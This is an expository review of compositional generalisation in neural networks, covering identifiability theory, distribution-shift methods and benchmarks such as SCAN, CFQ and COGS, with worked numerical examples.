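# Compositional generalisation in neural networks: formal definitions and identifiability results

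## Background: components, training data and what it means to identify a function

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Someone who has seen a green chair and a yellow lamp separately will recognise both the first time they appear side by side. Whether a neural network does the same depends on its training examples, the functions its architecture can express and the procedure that adjusts its weights. Researchers now try to establish mathematically when success on seen combinations implies success on unseen ones. Their central notion, identifiability, comes from statistics and econometrics.

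In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to neural networks as models of the mind. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity, and contrasted it with knowing a language from a phrase book, where one can memorise any page without the rest. On their account, people are systematic because the two thoughts consist of the same parts. The networks of the day had no such parts built in, so a network could have one ability and lack the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a network of that kind. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents the argument as a dilemma in which networks either fail to be systematic or succeed by merely implementing a symbolic system. The paper also reports David Chalmers's reply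 that the first half proves too much, since it would count equally against networks that do implement symbolic systems. Even if the reply is right, being a neural network does not guarantee systematic behaviour, which leaves the question of what would.

### Two shapes in an image

Suppose an image shows a triangle and a circle on a black canvas. Each shape has a position, a size and a colour. These quantities are the latent variables. They determine the pixels, which are all an observer sees. The triangle's latent variables form one component, z₁, and the circle's form another, z₂. The generator is the function f that turns the latent vector z = (z₁, z₂) into the observation x = f(z).

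Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, split such a generator into two steps. Component functions φ₁ and φ₂ draw each shape on a canvas of its own, and a composition function C lays one canvas over the other:

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂))

Drawing each shape is complicated, but overlaying the drawings is simple, so a learner that knows C and has mastered each shape alone has what it needs to draw every pair. The formula alone does not guarantee this, because every function fits it if φ₁ and φ₂ pass their inputs through unchanged and C computes all of f. The formula restricts f only when combined with assumptions about C.

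The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur under it. A training set has component coverage if every value of every component occurs somewhere in it. For example, it may show every version of the triangle and every version of the circle but omit most of the pairs. The recombination set contains all combinations of the values that occurred, whether or not they occurred together. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two balls that move up and down. Training shows each ball high, but never both at once, so the picture with both high belongs to the recombination set. If neither ball had ever been high, the task would be extrapolation, which is a different problem. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues,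 2023) points out that component coverage holds even if the training images trace a single curve through the latent space, with each value of each component occurring exactly once. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies the same vocabulary to language-model reasoning, with attributes of a task in place of shapes, and allows for leaving out recombinations whose parts are incompatible.

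The sprite experiment in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* shows that a network can fail on unseen pairs. In every training image, at least one of the two sprites had a fixed base form, so the support was the cross-shaped set of all (z₁, z₂) with z₁ = z₁⁰ or z₂ = z₂⁰. Wiedemer and colleagues trained an ordinary multi-layer network to produce the image from the true latent variables. They measured its performance by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always producing the average image. The network scored 0.948 on combinations of the training kind but −0.500 over the whole space of combinations. A network of the same kind, trained on randomly drawn combinations, scored 0.931 on both measures. The architecture could therefore evidently express the images, and the first network failed because its training data lacked the other combinations.

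That network's task was easier in one respect, because it received the latent variables as input. Many learners receive only images, so they need an encoder ĝ, which maps an image to estimated latent variables, and a decoder f̂, which maps latent variables back to an image. Training minimises the average of ‖f̂(ĝ(x)) − x‖² over the training images. The encoder may still mix the triangle and the circle in its code, even on the training images, or it may separate them there but not on new pairs.

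### When data fix an answer

Russin and colleagues retell a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans about a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, hence 100 sentences. One model of a speaker has an entry for each name and each predicate, and a rule for combining them. Another has 100 separate entries, one per sentence. For each sentence, both models give the same meaning, so the 100 sentences are not enough to distinguish them. Evans proposed introducing a new name in one sentence and testing whether the speaker understands it when it is combined with the other predicates.

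Statistics has a definition for this predicament. A model is a family of distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ, and Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call it identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions:

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂

Their example is a coin that lands heads with probability θ. Endless tossing determines θ, so the model is identifiable. If a computer instead draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" whenever the number is positive, the probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. The (μ, σ) pairs (1, 1) and (10, 10) both give about 84 per cent, and no number of tosses can distinguish them. A better algorithm would not help, because identifiability is a property of the model rather than the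 estimation method.

In the second model, the observations determine the ratio μ/σ but not μ itself. Such cases require a definition of identifiability that applies to single quantities, like the one in *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020). Under this definition, a quantity is identifiable if it takes the same value in every model that matches the observations. *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models* (2026) uses an equivalent criterion. The problem posed by an unseen combination of shapes has the same form as one of Basse and Bojinov's examples, in which the question is whether the answers people gave in a survey determine the distribution of the answers they withheld.

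Identifiability depends on a function class F, the set of functions assumed to contain the model or the true generator. Let S be the training support. The output at an unseen combination z* is identifiable if any two functions in F that agree everywhere on S also agree at z*. If this condition holds, it still holds after removing functions from F or adding points to S.

A learner that sees only images can never determine the latent variables without some ambiguity. Lachapelle and colleagues show why. For any invertible function v on the latent space, replacing the generator f by f∘v and the latent vector z by v⁻¹(z) leaves the images unchanged, because f(v(v⁻¹(z))) = f(z). Some choices of v are harmless, such as swapping the order of triangle and circle. Another harmless choice, used as an example in *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025), is to describe colour by hue, saturation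 and value instead of red, green and blue. Other choices mix the triangle's position with the circle's colour, and the resulting code cannot be used to recombine shapes. A representation is disentangled if only the harmless ambiguities remain, so that each learned component matches exactly one true component. Since recovery is impossible in general without further assumptions, every positive result restricts the decoder, the distribution of the latent variables, or both.

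### A table with one missing cell

Four numbers are enough to show how much depends on the function class. Let a = 1 if the triangle is enlarged and b = 1 if the circle is enlarged, and let f(a, b) be the extra lit area compared with the base picture, in thousands of pixels. Training covers three of the four cases:

| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 3 |
| a = 1 | 2 | unseen |

Each value of a and each value of b occurs, so the table has component coverage. Suppose first that f is additive, a sum of one term for each component: f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b). Then

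f(1,1) = g(1) + h(1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0) = 2 + 3 − 0 = 5

The terms g(0) and h(0) cancel, so the missing cell must be 5. Adding 1 to every value of g and subtracting 1 from every value of h leaves every sum unchanged, so the data do not determine g and h themselves. The missing cell is still identifiable because every admissible pair of g and h gives it the same value.

If the components can interact, the function may have the form 2a + 3b + c·ab. The product ab is zero in all three seen cells, so every such function fits the training data perfectly, whatever the value of c. More measurements of those cells would not narrow down c. In the fourth cell the function equals 5 + c, which could be any number if c is unbounded. If c is known from elsewhere to lie between −1 and 1, the value lies between 4 and 6, a range that Basse and Bojinov would call the identification region.

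The interaction c reflects how much the two shapes overlap in the picture. If the enlarged shapes overlap by a thousand pixels, the lit area is 4 and c is −1. Additivity means that the shapes never overlap, and three pictures without overlap cannot establish that a fourth will have none.

Additive functions are not the only class that determines f(1,1). Lachapelle and colleagues remark that their results carry over when a known invertible function acts on the sum, since one can undo it before analysing the data. Suppose that log(1 + f) is additive. Then 1 + f is a product of one factor for each component. Its known values are 1, 3 and 4, so the missing one must be 3 × 4 / 1 = 12, and f(1,1) is 11. Both classes fit the three observations exactly and each gives a unique value for f(1,1), so the choice between 5, the additive answer, and 11 depends on the function class and not on the data.

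A learner can give the same answer on every run and still be wrong. If the shapes do overlap and the true value is 4, a learner confined to additive functions that fits the three cells will return 5 every time. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties of learned representations. Statistical identifiability means that every optimal solution yields the same representation, up to simple transformations and a small tolerance. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the latent variables that produced the data. They give the analogy of fitting a straight line to a curved relationship, which produces the same slope each time although the true relationship has no single slope. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a learner is correct on unseen combinations.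 The theorem about additive functions gives the true value only if the true generator is also additive.

### Infinite data, finite samples and gradient descent

Identifiability is a question about unlimited data. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term in 1949, wanted a "clear separation" between this question and the difficulties that come from finite samples (quoted in Basse and Bojinov). A further question for neural networks is whether training arrives at the solution that the theory describes.

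Sample size matters even when the answer is identifiable. An additive table with ten rows and ten columns has 100 cells, but one complete row and one complete column (19 cells) determine the rest if the measurements are exact. Noisy measurements must be repeated, and errors in the seen cells add up in the predictions for unseen ones. *What makes Models Compositional?* (2024) gives a finite-sample guarantee for a class of compositional functions. The number of training examples it requires can grow in proportion to |A| + |B|, where |A| and |B| are the numbers of values the two parts can take, while the number of combinations is |A|·|B|. The guarantee assumes that the learner has already reached a low training error, so it does not address whether training will achieve this.

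Reizinger and colleagues note that identifiability results describe models at the global optimum of the loss, with infinite data, and do not account for initialisation or the speed of learning. Real training may stop just short of the optimum, where models with slightly different losses can behave quite differently.

The sprite experiment bears mainly on the first of these questions. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to lower the error, found a function that fitted the training combinations well. Networks of the same kind did well on all combinations when the training combinations were random. Most likely, an unrestricted network could fit the data on the cross-shaped support with many different functions, and training found a wrong one.

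Suppose the model w₀ + w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab is trained by gradient descent on the three seen cells of the small table, with squared error as the loss. The gradient with respect to w₃ is a sum of errors, each multiplied by ab, and ab is zero in every seen cell, so w₃ never changes. With a small enough step size, the other weights converge to 0, 2 and 3, and the prediction for the missing cell is 5 plus the initial value of w₃. If w₃ starts at 0, the prediction is 5, which is the additive answer, although the function class does not require it. If w₃ starts at 6, the prediction is 11. Whatever leads a learner to one function that fits the data rather than another is called inductive bias, and in this example it consists entirely of the initial value of w₃.

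## What "out of distribution" means, and where new combinations fit

A test input is out of distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. This definition covers several problems. The test set may contain the same kinds of picture as the training set in different proportions, or it may contain things absent from the training set. It may also contain new pairs of familiar shapes, a case that most of the older theory was not designed to handle.

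The most studied case is covariate shift. Writing X for the input and Y for the output, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it as a change in P(X) between training and test while P(Y | X) stays the same. New pairs of shapes fit this definition. For a network that draws pictures, the input is the latent vector z, and the generator does not change. The definition covers test inputs that could have occurred in training as well as those that could not. *Contextures* (2025) therefore divides covariate shift into subpopulation shift, where the test support lies inside the training support, and a second kind, where the test support may extend beyond it.

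### Four training sets on a square

Suppose two components each have one latent variable, z₁ and z₂ respectively, with five possible values, so there are 25 combinations. In the drawings below, z₁ runs from left to right and z₂ from bottom to top. Filled cells occur in training, and all 25 cells occur equally often in the test.

```
Full square      L-shape          Diagonal band    Gap in z₁

■ ■ ■ ■ ■        ■ · · · ·        · · · ■ ■        ■ ■ · ■ ■
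■ ■ ■ ■ ■        ■ · · · ·        · · ■ ■ ■        ■ ■ · ■ ■
■ ■ ■ ■ ■        ■ · · · ·        · ■ ■ ■ ·        ■ ■ · ■ ■
■ ■ ■ ■ ■        ■ · · · ·        ■ ■ ■ · ·        ■ ■ · ■ ■
■ ■ ■ ■ ■        ■ ■ ■ ■ ■        ■ ■ · · ·        ■ ■ · ■ ■
```

| Training support | Cells seen | Values seen | Problem at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full square | 25 | all of z₁ and z₂ | at most a change of frequencies |
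| L-shape | 9 | all of z₁ and z₂ | new combinations |
| Diagonal band | 13 | all of z₁ and z₂ | new combinations |
| Gap in z₁ | 20 | four of five for z₁, all of z₂ | interpolation |

Wiedemer and colleagues call a problem compositional only if the training set has component coverage. The L-shape and the diagonal band both have it, because the joint support grows to 25 cells without either component taking a new value. The L-shape is the support from the sprite experiment, with each base form placed at the end of its range. The training set with a gap contains more cells than either, but recombining seen values cannot produce the missing column. Filling that column is interpolation, whereas it would be extrapolation if the column lay at the edge of the square. This distinction requires ordered values, so it applies to sizes but not to a list of shapes.

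Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark on these distinctions in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. Their composition split removes a corner of the latent space from training, their interpolation split removes values at intervals, and their extrapolation split tests on values beyond the training range, such as large objects after training on small and medium ones. They trained more than 2,000 models, covering 17 learning methods, to recover the latent variables from images, and all of them struggled. When one latent variable fell outside its training range, the models tended to predict a value inside the range, but their predictions for the other variables stayed fairly accurate. That tendency cannot explain errors on new combinations, because the correct values there are all in range.

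No test point occurs in training in any of these splits, including a random one used for comparison. A cell missing from the middle of a well-covered region is therefore as much "out of support" as a whole missing corner, although a learner can infer far more about the cell from its neighbours.

### Reweighting cannot fill an empty cell

When only the frequencies change, importance weighting corrects for the difference. Each training example (x, y) receives the weight

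w(x, y) = p_test(x, y) / p_train(x, y)

and the learner minimises the weighted average loss. Examples that are twice as common in the test as in training count double. The factor p_train cancels in the average, so the weighted training loss equals the test loss for every function, provided that the training support contains the test support.

The small table from the previous section, with three seen cells and one unseen, shows what happens otherwise. Let training visit the three seen cells equally often, and the test all four. Each seen cell gets the weight (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4. With ℓ for the loss in a cell, the weighted training loss is

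¼ (ℓ₀₀ + ℓ₀₁ + ℓ₁₀)

whereas the test loss also includes ¼ ℓ₁₁. The weight of the missing cell would be a division by zero, but no training example carries it, so the calculation goes through without any warning. If the test consists only of the missing cell, the supports are disjoint and every training weight is zero. All functions then have the same weighted loss, and minimising it selects nothing.

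Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove in general that, for a strictly positive loss, the weighted objective underestimates the test risk if part of the test support lies outside the training support. They illustrate this with a two-by-two grid of squares containing red and blue points. Training covers only the left pair, red above blue. In one version of the task the right pair is coloured the same way, and in the other the colours are reversed. The training weights are ½ in both versions, so the objective is identical. An importance-weighting method did very well in the first version, where the simplest extension of the boundary, straight across, is correct, and failed in the second, where that extension gives 50 per cent accuracy.

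To address this, Fang and colleagues add labelled test examples from the uncovered region directly to the training objective. This works, but only because the region is then no longer unseen. Ordinary weighting does little better when the region contains a few training examples, because these can receive such large weights that the estimate effectively depends on a handful of points, as *Mandoline* (2021) describes. Many analyses avoid the problem by assumption. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) gives as examples the positivity assumption in causal inference and the overlap assumption in importance sampling.

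### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, took another route. They did not assume that the labelling rule stays the same, and asked how large the error in a new "target" domain can be, given the error in the "source" domain that supplied the training data. For a classifier h with two possible outputs, chosen from a class H, their answer is

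ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the probabilities that h mislabels an input from the source distribution D_S and the target distribution D_T, respectively. The divergence d compares the two distributions using pairs of classifiers in H. Each pair has a disagreement rate on source inputs and another on target inputs, and ½ d is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) that any single classifier h* in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both domains.

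The bound follows from adding three inequalities. First, the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. Second, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most ½ d. Third, the disagreement rate on source inputs is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*), because h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. A version for finite samples has one more term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.

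The divergence can be estimated without labels, but quantifying a term like λ usually takes some labelled target data, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes. In many applications, λ is therefore just assumed to be small.

No error rate exceeds 1, so a bound of 1 or more is uninformative. Suppose the four-cell table now has labels 0 and 1 instead of areas. The source contains the three seen cells in equal proportions, and the target contains only the fourth. If H contains all 16 ways of labelling the table, two classifiers can agree on every seen cell and disagree on the fourth. Then ½ d = 1 and the bound is uninformative, as it should be, because the seen labels do not identify the missing one.

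Now suppose that H contains only the eight labellings with an even number of ones, including the true labelling, so λ = 0. The three seen labels determine the fourth, so a learner that fits them has a target error of 0. But two labellings in H can differ in the fourth cell and one seen cell. They then disagree on one third of source inputs and all target inputs, so ½ d = 2/3. The bound therefore allows a target error of up to 2/3, because it takes the largest difference over all pairs in H, including pairs that the training labels have ruled out. It is valid, but it makes little use of the structure that would let a learner succeed on new combinations.

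Later bounds in this tradition replaced λ by the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this difference is not well defined when the supports do not match, because the source distribution does not determine the source rule outside its own support. They instead use optimal transport, which matches two distributions with the smallest total distance, to pair target inputs with mostly nearby source inputs and compare the labels within each pair. The resulting bound requires that the learned function and the loss change at a limited rate, and it can be estimated from labelled data in both domains. However, nearness is a weak guide to new combinations. In the table of areas, the unseen cell's neighbours had the values 2 and 3, while the additive answer was 5.

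### The worst case over environments

Another line of work assumes that the training data come from several environments, such as different countries or cameras. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, define the goal as a small worst-case risk

R_OOD(f) = max R_e(f), over all environments e in a family E

where R_e(f) is the average loss in environment e, and E includes environments that supplied no training data. Researchers usually call this setting domain generalisation, but the name does not settle how the supports are related. *Contextures* uses it for test supports that may extend beyond training, while *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) describes it as assuming training domains that jointly cover the test support. The target quantity varies too: *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) mentions work that minimises the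 average error over domains, which amounts to the error on one large mixed domain.

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three variables. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ², Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ², X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

If σ² is 10, the best linear prediction of Y is about 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂. If σ² is 20, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95. The best linear prediction from X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both cases. Any predictor that relies on X₂ fails badly in an environment that sets X₂ to a million, so predicting from X₁ alone has the best worst case, even though it fits the training data less well. To find such stable rules, invariant risk minimisation searches for a representation of the input on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment.

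Invariant risk minimization has known failures. For a linear model, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that the solution relies on unstable features unless there are more training environments than unstable feature dimensions. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs an example with more than one invariant predictor, where the predictor that performs best in training performs worse than another in the worst case.

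Arjovsky and colleagues' example of cows and camels shows most clearly how invariance relates to new combinations. Most cows in the training pictures stand on green pasture and most camels in deserts, and the network fails on cows at the beach. If 80 per cent of the cows in one country and 90 per cent in another stand on grass, cows off the grass are rare but not absent, and the difference in proportions shows that the background is unreliable. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, in every environment, the animal and the landscape would predict the label equally well, and invariance could not separate them.

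Moreover, the correct label here depends only on the animal. If a representation discards the landscape, it represents a new combination as a familiar animal, so there is no longer an empty cell. A network that must draw or describe both shapes cannot discard either.

### Mechanisms shared between domains

Causal transportability theory describes a shift by which parts of the data-generating process change. In a structural causal model, each variable results from a mechanism, meaning a function of its direct causes together with the distribution of its noise. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) lists the variables whose mechanisms may differ between two domains and assumes that all other mechanisms are the same. In these terms, covariate shift means that the mechanism for X may change but the mechanism for Y does not. A quantity is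 transportable if every model that fits the source data and these assumptions gives it the same value in the target domain. In other words, it is identifiable from the source data and the assumptions. If it is not transportable, one can still look for the worst value that the data and assumptions allow.

One of their examples shows why low training error is poor evidence that a classifier will transport to the target domain. One classifier had errors of 1 and 4 per cent in two source domains but 49 per cent in the target, where an input it used became pure noise. A second used only direct causes of the label and had an error of 20 per cent in every domain. A third used an effect of the label whose mechanism stayed the same, and had errors between 3 and 5 per cent.

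Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, extend the theory to compositions of mechanisms. Suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ are digits. In the source, Y is X₁ − X₂ modulo 10, with occasional random errors; in the target it is X₃ − X₂. No subset of the three inputs has the same relation to Y in both domains, so a search for stable inputs would find none. But both domains use subtraction, so a learner that knows which input plays which role can learn subtraction from the source, apply it to X₃ and X₂, and predict in the target without any target data.

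Longer chains work in the same way. The source may contain separate variables for the maximum, the minimum and the difference of two numbers, while the target asks for their greatest common divisor. No source variable computes that, but repeating the three operations does. Suppose that k steps of the target computation have a matching mechanism in the source and u steps do not. With N source and n target examples, the excess error is at most of the order

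k·V^(c+1) / (ε²N) + u·V^(c+1) / (εn)

where V is the number of values a variable can take, c is the largest number of direct causes, and ε is a lower limit on the probability of each combination of values. If every step has a match, the second term vanishes and source data suffice.

If the learner does not know the structure, it can try every possible structure and choose among them using held-out target data. For a computation of T steps, this search adds an error of order √(T³ log T / n), so longer computations add more error. Computing the greatest common divisor takes about 3V steps using subtraction, but about 3 log₂ V if the remainder operation is available in the source. In an experiment on digits with remainders available, the search needed about 20 target examples, with intermediate steps included, to come close to a learner that knew the true structure. With 1,000 examples, it gave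 the exact answer in about 99 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent for a learner trained only on target data.

These results rest on different assumptions from those that restrict the generator. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim require discrete, observed variables without hidden common causes, and every combination of values must have a probability above ε in both domains. The source therefore includes subtraction on every pair of digits, and the target connects the mechanisms in a new way. With two shapes in an image, the connections stay fixed, but some pairs of values are missing from the source. The latent variables are also observed only through pixels, and a noiseless generator x = f(z) violates the probability condition even when no pairs are missing, because each z permits only one x.

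Transportability theory allows a mechanism to be any function. This causes no problem when the source data cover every input to the mechanism. In the small table, the source data omit the fourth cell, so knowing that training and test share the same f does not determine that cell's value. Determining it requires a restriction on the form of f, such as additivity.

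## Defining compositional generalisation by held-out tests

Much experimental work, especially on language, does not restrict the form of f. Researchers instead define compositional generalisation by a test, in which they train a model on some combinations of parts and measure its accuracy on other combinations of the same parts. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) states the condition for language tasks. Each example applies a composition rule to some primitives, such as words. Every primitive and every rule in the test must also occur in training, but no combination of primitives and rule may occur in both. In the terms used for the two shapes, the training set has component coverage, and the test examples come from elsewhere in the recombination set. Russin and colleagues point out that this test is close to Evans's,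 although the name is new.

### Three benchmarks

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands paired with action sequences. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" translates to LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The models tested were recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then produce the actions one at a time. In the add-jump split, the training set includes all commands for the other actions, but "jump" occurs only by itself. The test commands combine "jump" with other words, as in "jump twice".

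The architecture with the best overall results scored 99.7 per cent on a random split and 0.08 per cent on add-jump. When "turn left" replaced "jump", it scored 90.0 per cent. Lake and Baroni attribute the higher score to the action LTURN also appearing in the output for other training commands, such as "walk left", which gives the network examples of its use. JUMP appears only on its own in training. Both splits fit the definition equally well, so the definition doesn't capture how much harder one is than the other.

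Holding out one word is also a rather arbitrary choice. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced a measure of how compositional a split is. Its dataset, CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), pairs 239,357 English questions, such as "Did Dianna Rhodes's spouse produce Soldier Blue?", with database queries. A program generated each question by applying a series of rules. The individual rules are the "atoms", and the ways they combine are the "compounds". A good split has similar atoms in training and test but different compounds. If training contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a suitable test question is "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

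To compare two frequency distributions P and Q, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Let V be the training set and W the test set. F_A stands for the frequencies of atoms, and F_C for those of compounds, with weights that prevent overlapping compounds from counting twice. The atom and compound divergences are

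D_A(V‖W) = 1 − C_0.5(F_A(V)‖F_A(W))

D_C(V‖W) = 1 − C_0.1(F_C(V)‖F_C(W))

With an exponent of 0.1, D_C depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often. Suppose there are two compounds, A and B, which make up 10 and 90 per cent of the test set. If A makes up 90 per cent of the training set and B makes up 10 per cent, D_C is about 0.15. If B never occurs in training, D_C is about 0.87.

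Keysers and colleagues searched for splits with the highest possible compound divergence (D_C) while keeping atom divergence (D_A) at or below 0.02. Three architectures scored 97 to 99 per cent on random splits but 15 to 19 per cent on these, despite having about 96,000 training examples. Across splits, compound divergence explained 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy, whereas differences in length explained 11 to 22 per cent. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also falls as compound divergence rises in architectures designed for compositional generalisation.

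A split with high compound divergence may still have some compounds in both the training and test sets. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, objected that such a split need not follow any principled linguistic distinction. In their own benchmark, the tested combinations never occur in training. The task is to translate an English sentence into a logical formula that records who did what. Lexical cases put a familiar word into a familiar structure. For example, training contains "A hedgehog ate the cake" but never has "hedgehog" as an object, and the test contains "The baby liked the hedgehog". In structural cases, the structure itself is new. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training, but the test sentence "The cake on the table burned" has one as its subject.

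Kim and Linzen's models scored 96 to 99 per cent on new sentences like those in training. On the held-out cases, a transformer scored 35 per cent and two recurrent networks scored 32 and 16 per cent. Accuracy was at or near zero in every structural case. Giving the models 100 training examples of each held-out word instead of one raised accuracy considerably, but only in lexical cases.

Fu and Liu report more recent scores for two open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They fine-tuned the models first on correct outputs and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model according to its complete answer. The table gives each model's best result in per cent.

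| Test | Original score | Llama, 2026 | Qwen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90.0 | 71.5 | 79.1 |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 13.8 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| CFQ, high compound divergence | 14.9–18.9 | 83.9 | 80.8 |
| COGS, held-out cases | 16–35 | 83.9 | 83.2 |

Scores on CFQ and COGS have risen greatly. Scores have barely changed on the SCAN test of longer sequences, in which models train on sequences of up to 22 actions and are tested on sequences of 24 or more. On SCAN's "turn left" test, two models with billions of parameters did worse than Lake and Baroni's small network, though the training procedures differed. Both of these larger models are still much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, which may well do better.

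Newer evaluations often vary the difficulty instead. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) describes SCAN as a strong out-of-distribution test, but of limited use for studying how accuracy changes with difficulty, because its difficulty is roughly constant. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) varies the number of reasoning steps from 4 to 32, and GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5 all became less accurate as the number of steps increased.

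### Five properties

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers disagreed about whether networks are compositional partly because they meant different things by the word. They distinguished five properties and tested each in an artificial language of string operations, in which "repeat A B C" means A B C A B C. The last column shows the results for a transformer, which had an accuracy of 0.92 on ordinary test examples.

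| Property | Question | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Can the model recombine known parts? | "swap repeat", after training on each operation but never on this pair | 0.72 |
| Productivity | Can it handle longer inputs? | nine or more operations, after training on at most eight | 0.50 |
| Substitutivity | Does a synonym leave the output unchanged? | using "repeat_syn", a synonym that occurs only in very short training inputs, for "repeat" | 0.90 |
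| Localism | Does the model work out the smaller parts first? | replacing "echo A B" in a longer input with its result, A B B | 0.54 |
| Overgeneralisation | Does the model apply rules even to exceptions? | answering C C B A to "reverse echo A B C", which training lists as A B C C | 0.88 |

The systematicity and productivity scores are accuracies on held-out inputs. The substitutivity and localism scores measure how often two outputs match, whether or not they are correct. The overgeneralisation score is the largest share of exceptions to which the model applied the regular rule at any point in training.

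A localism test can reveal a problem that accuracy does not show. In a typical error, the model solved "reverse echo A B C D E" but failed on "reverse A B C D E E", which is the same problem with "echo" already applied. The training data never applied an operation directly to more than five letters. The model had probably learned to apply "reverse echo" as a single unit, so it failed when the test separated the two operations.

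Hupkes and colleagues did not intend the five properties as a standard that every model should meet. A model that always overgeneralised, for example, would never learn irregular verbs. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) tests four of the properties and leaves out localism because its models are local by construction.

### Whether training determines the expected answer

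The training data may not determine the expected answer to a held-out test. Lake and Baroni considered that their network might have failed because it had no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some composed "jump" commands to training. With 8 of these commands, the best network scored 38.3 per cent on the remaining ones, and with 32 it scored 88.4 per cent. They concluded that a lack of evidence was not the only reason for the original failure.

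This shows that the network needs many examples, but not that the original training set had only one correct continuation. That depends on the function class. If every admissible function obeys the rule

translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)

for every command x, then "jump" alone determines "jump twice". If the class also contains functions that treat "jump" as an exception, the answer is as open as the missing cell in the two-by-two table.

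Hupkes and colleagues, for example, added exceptions to their language. A training set with no instance of "reverse echo" is compatible with both the regular language, in which "reverse echo A B C" means C C B A, and the irregular one, in which it means A B C C. No learner could tell from the data which one it was learning, yet a systematicity test would count only the regular answer as correct.

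The COGS benchmark requires a model that has seen "Jane shipped the cake to John" to understand "Jane shipped John the cake". Kim and Linzen point out that not every verb allows both forms. One can donate a book to a museum, but "donate the museum a book" is not English. They left such verbs out of the benchmark. They also acknowledge that a model could fill the gaps in its training data systematically in many ways, and that they expect the way that matches human generalisation. This is reasonable to measure, but one cannot tell from a low score whether the model missed something in the data or learned a different function that also fits the data.

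### Pretraining and special-purpose rules

A held-out combination is new only relative to the data the experimenter controls. The web text used to pretrain a language model probably contains many sentences with "hedgehog" as an object. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) repeats and extends an earlier experiment that replaced words in the benchmark with ones that did not occur in pretraining. Accuracy fell drastically for pretrained models but not for models trained from scratch. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem combination leakage and argue that it grows with the amount of pretraining text. Leakage may account for some of the rise in COGS and CFQ scores. The benchmarks have also been public for years, so the training data of recent models may include the test items themselves.

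Leakage is unlikely to explain the whole benefit of pretraining, though. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that pretraining only on non-English text, or only on program code, also improved results on SCAN and COGS significantly. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made them worse. Some of what a model learns from other languages or code evidently carries over to new combinations of English words.

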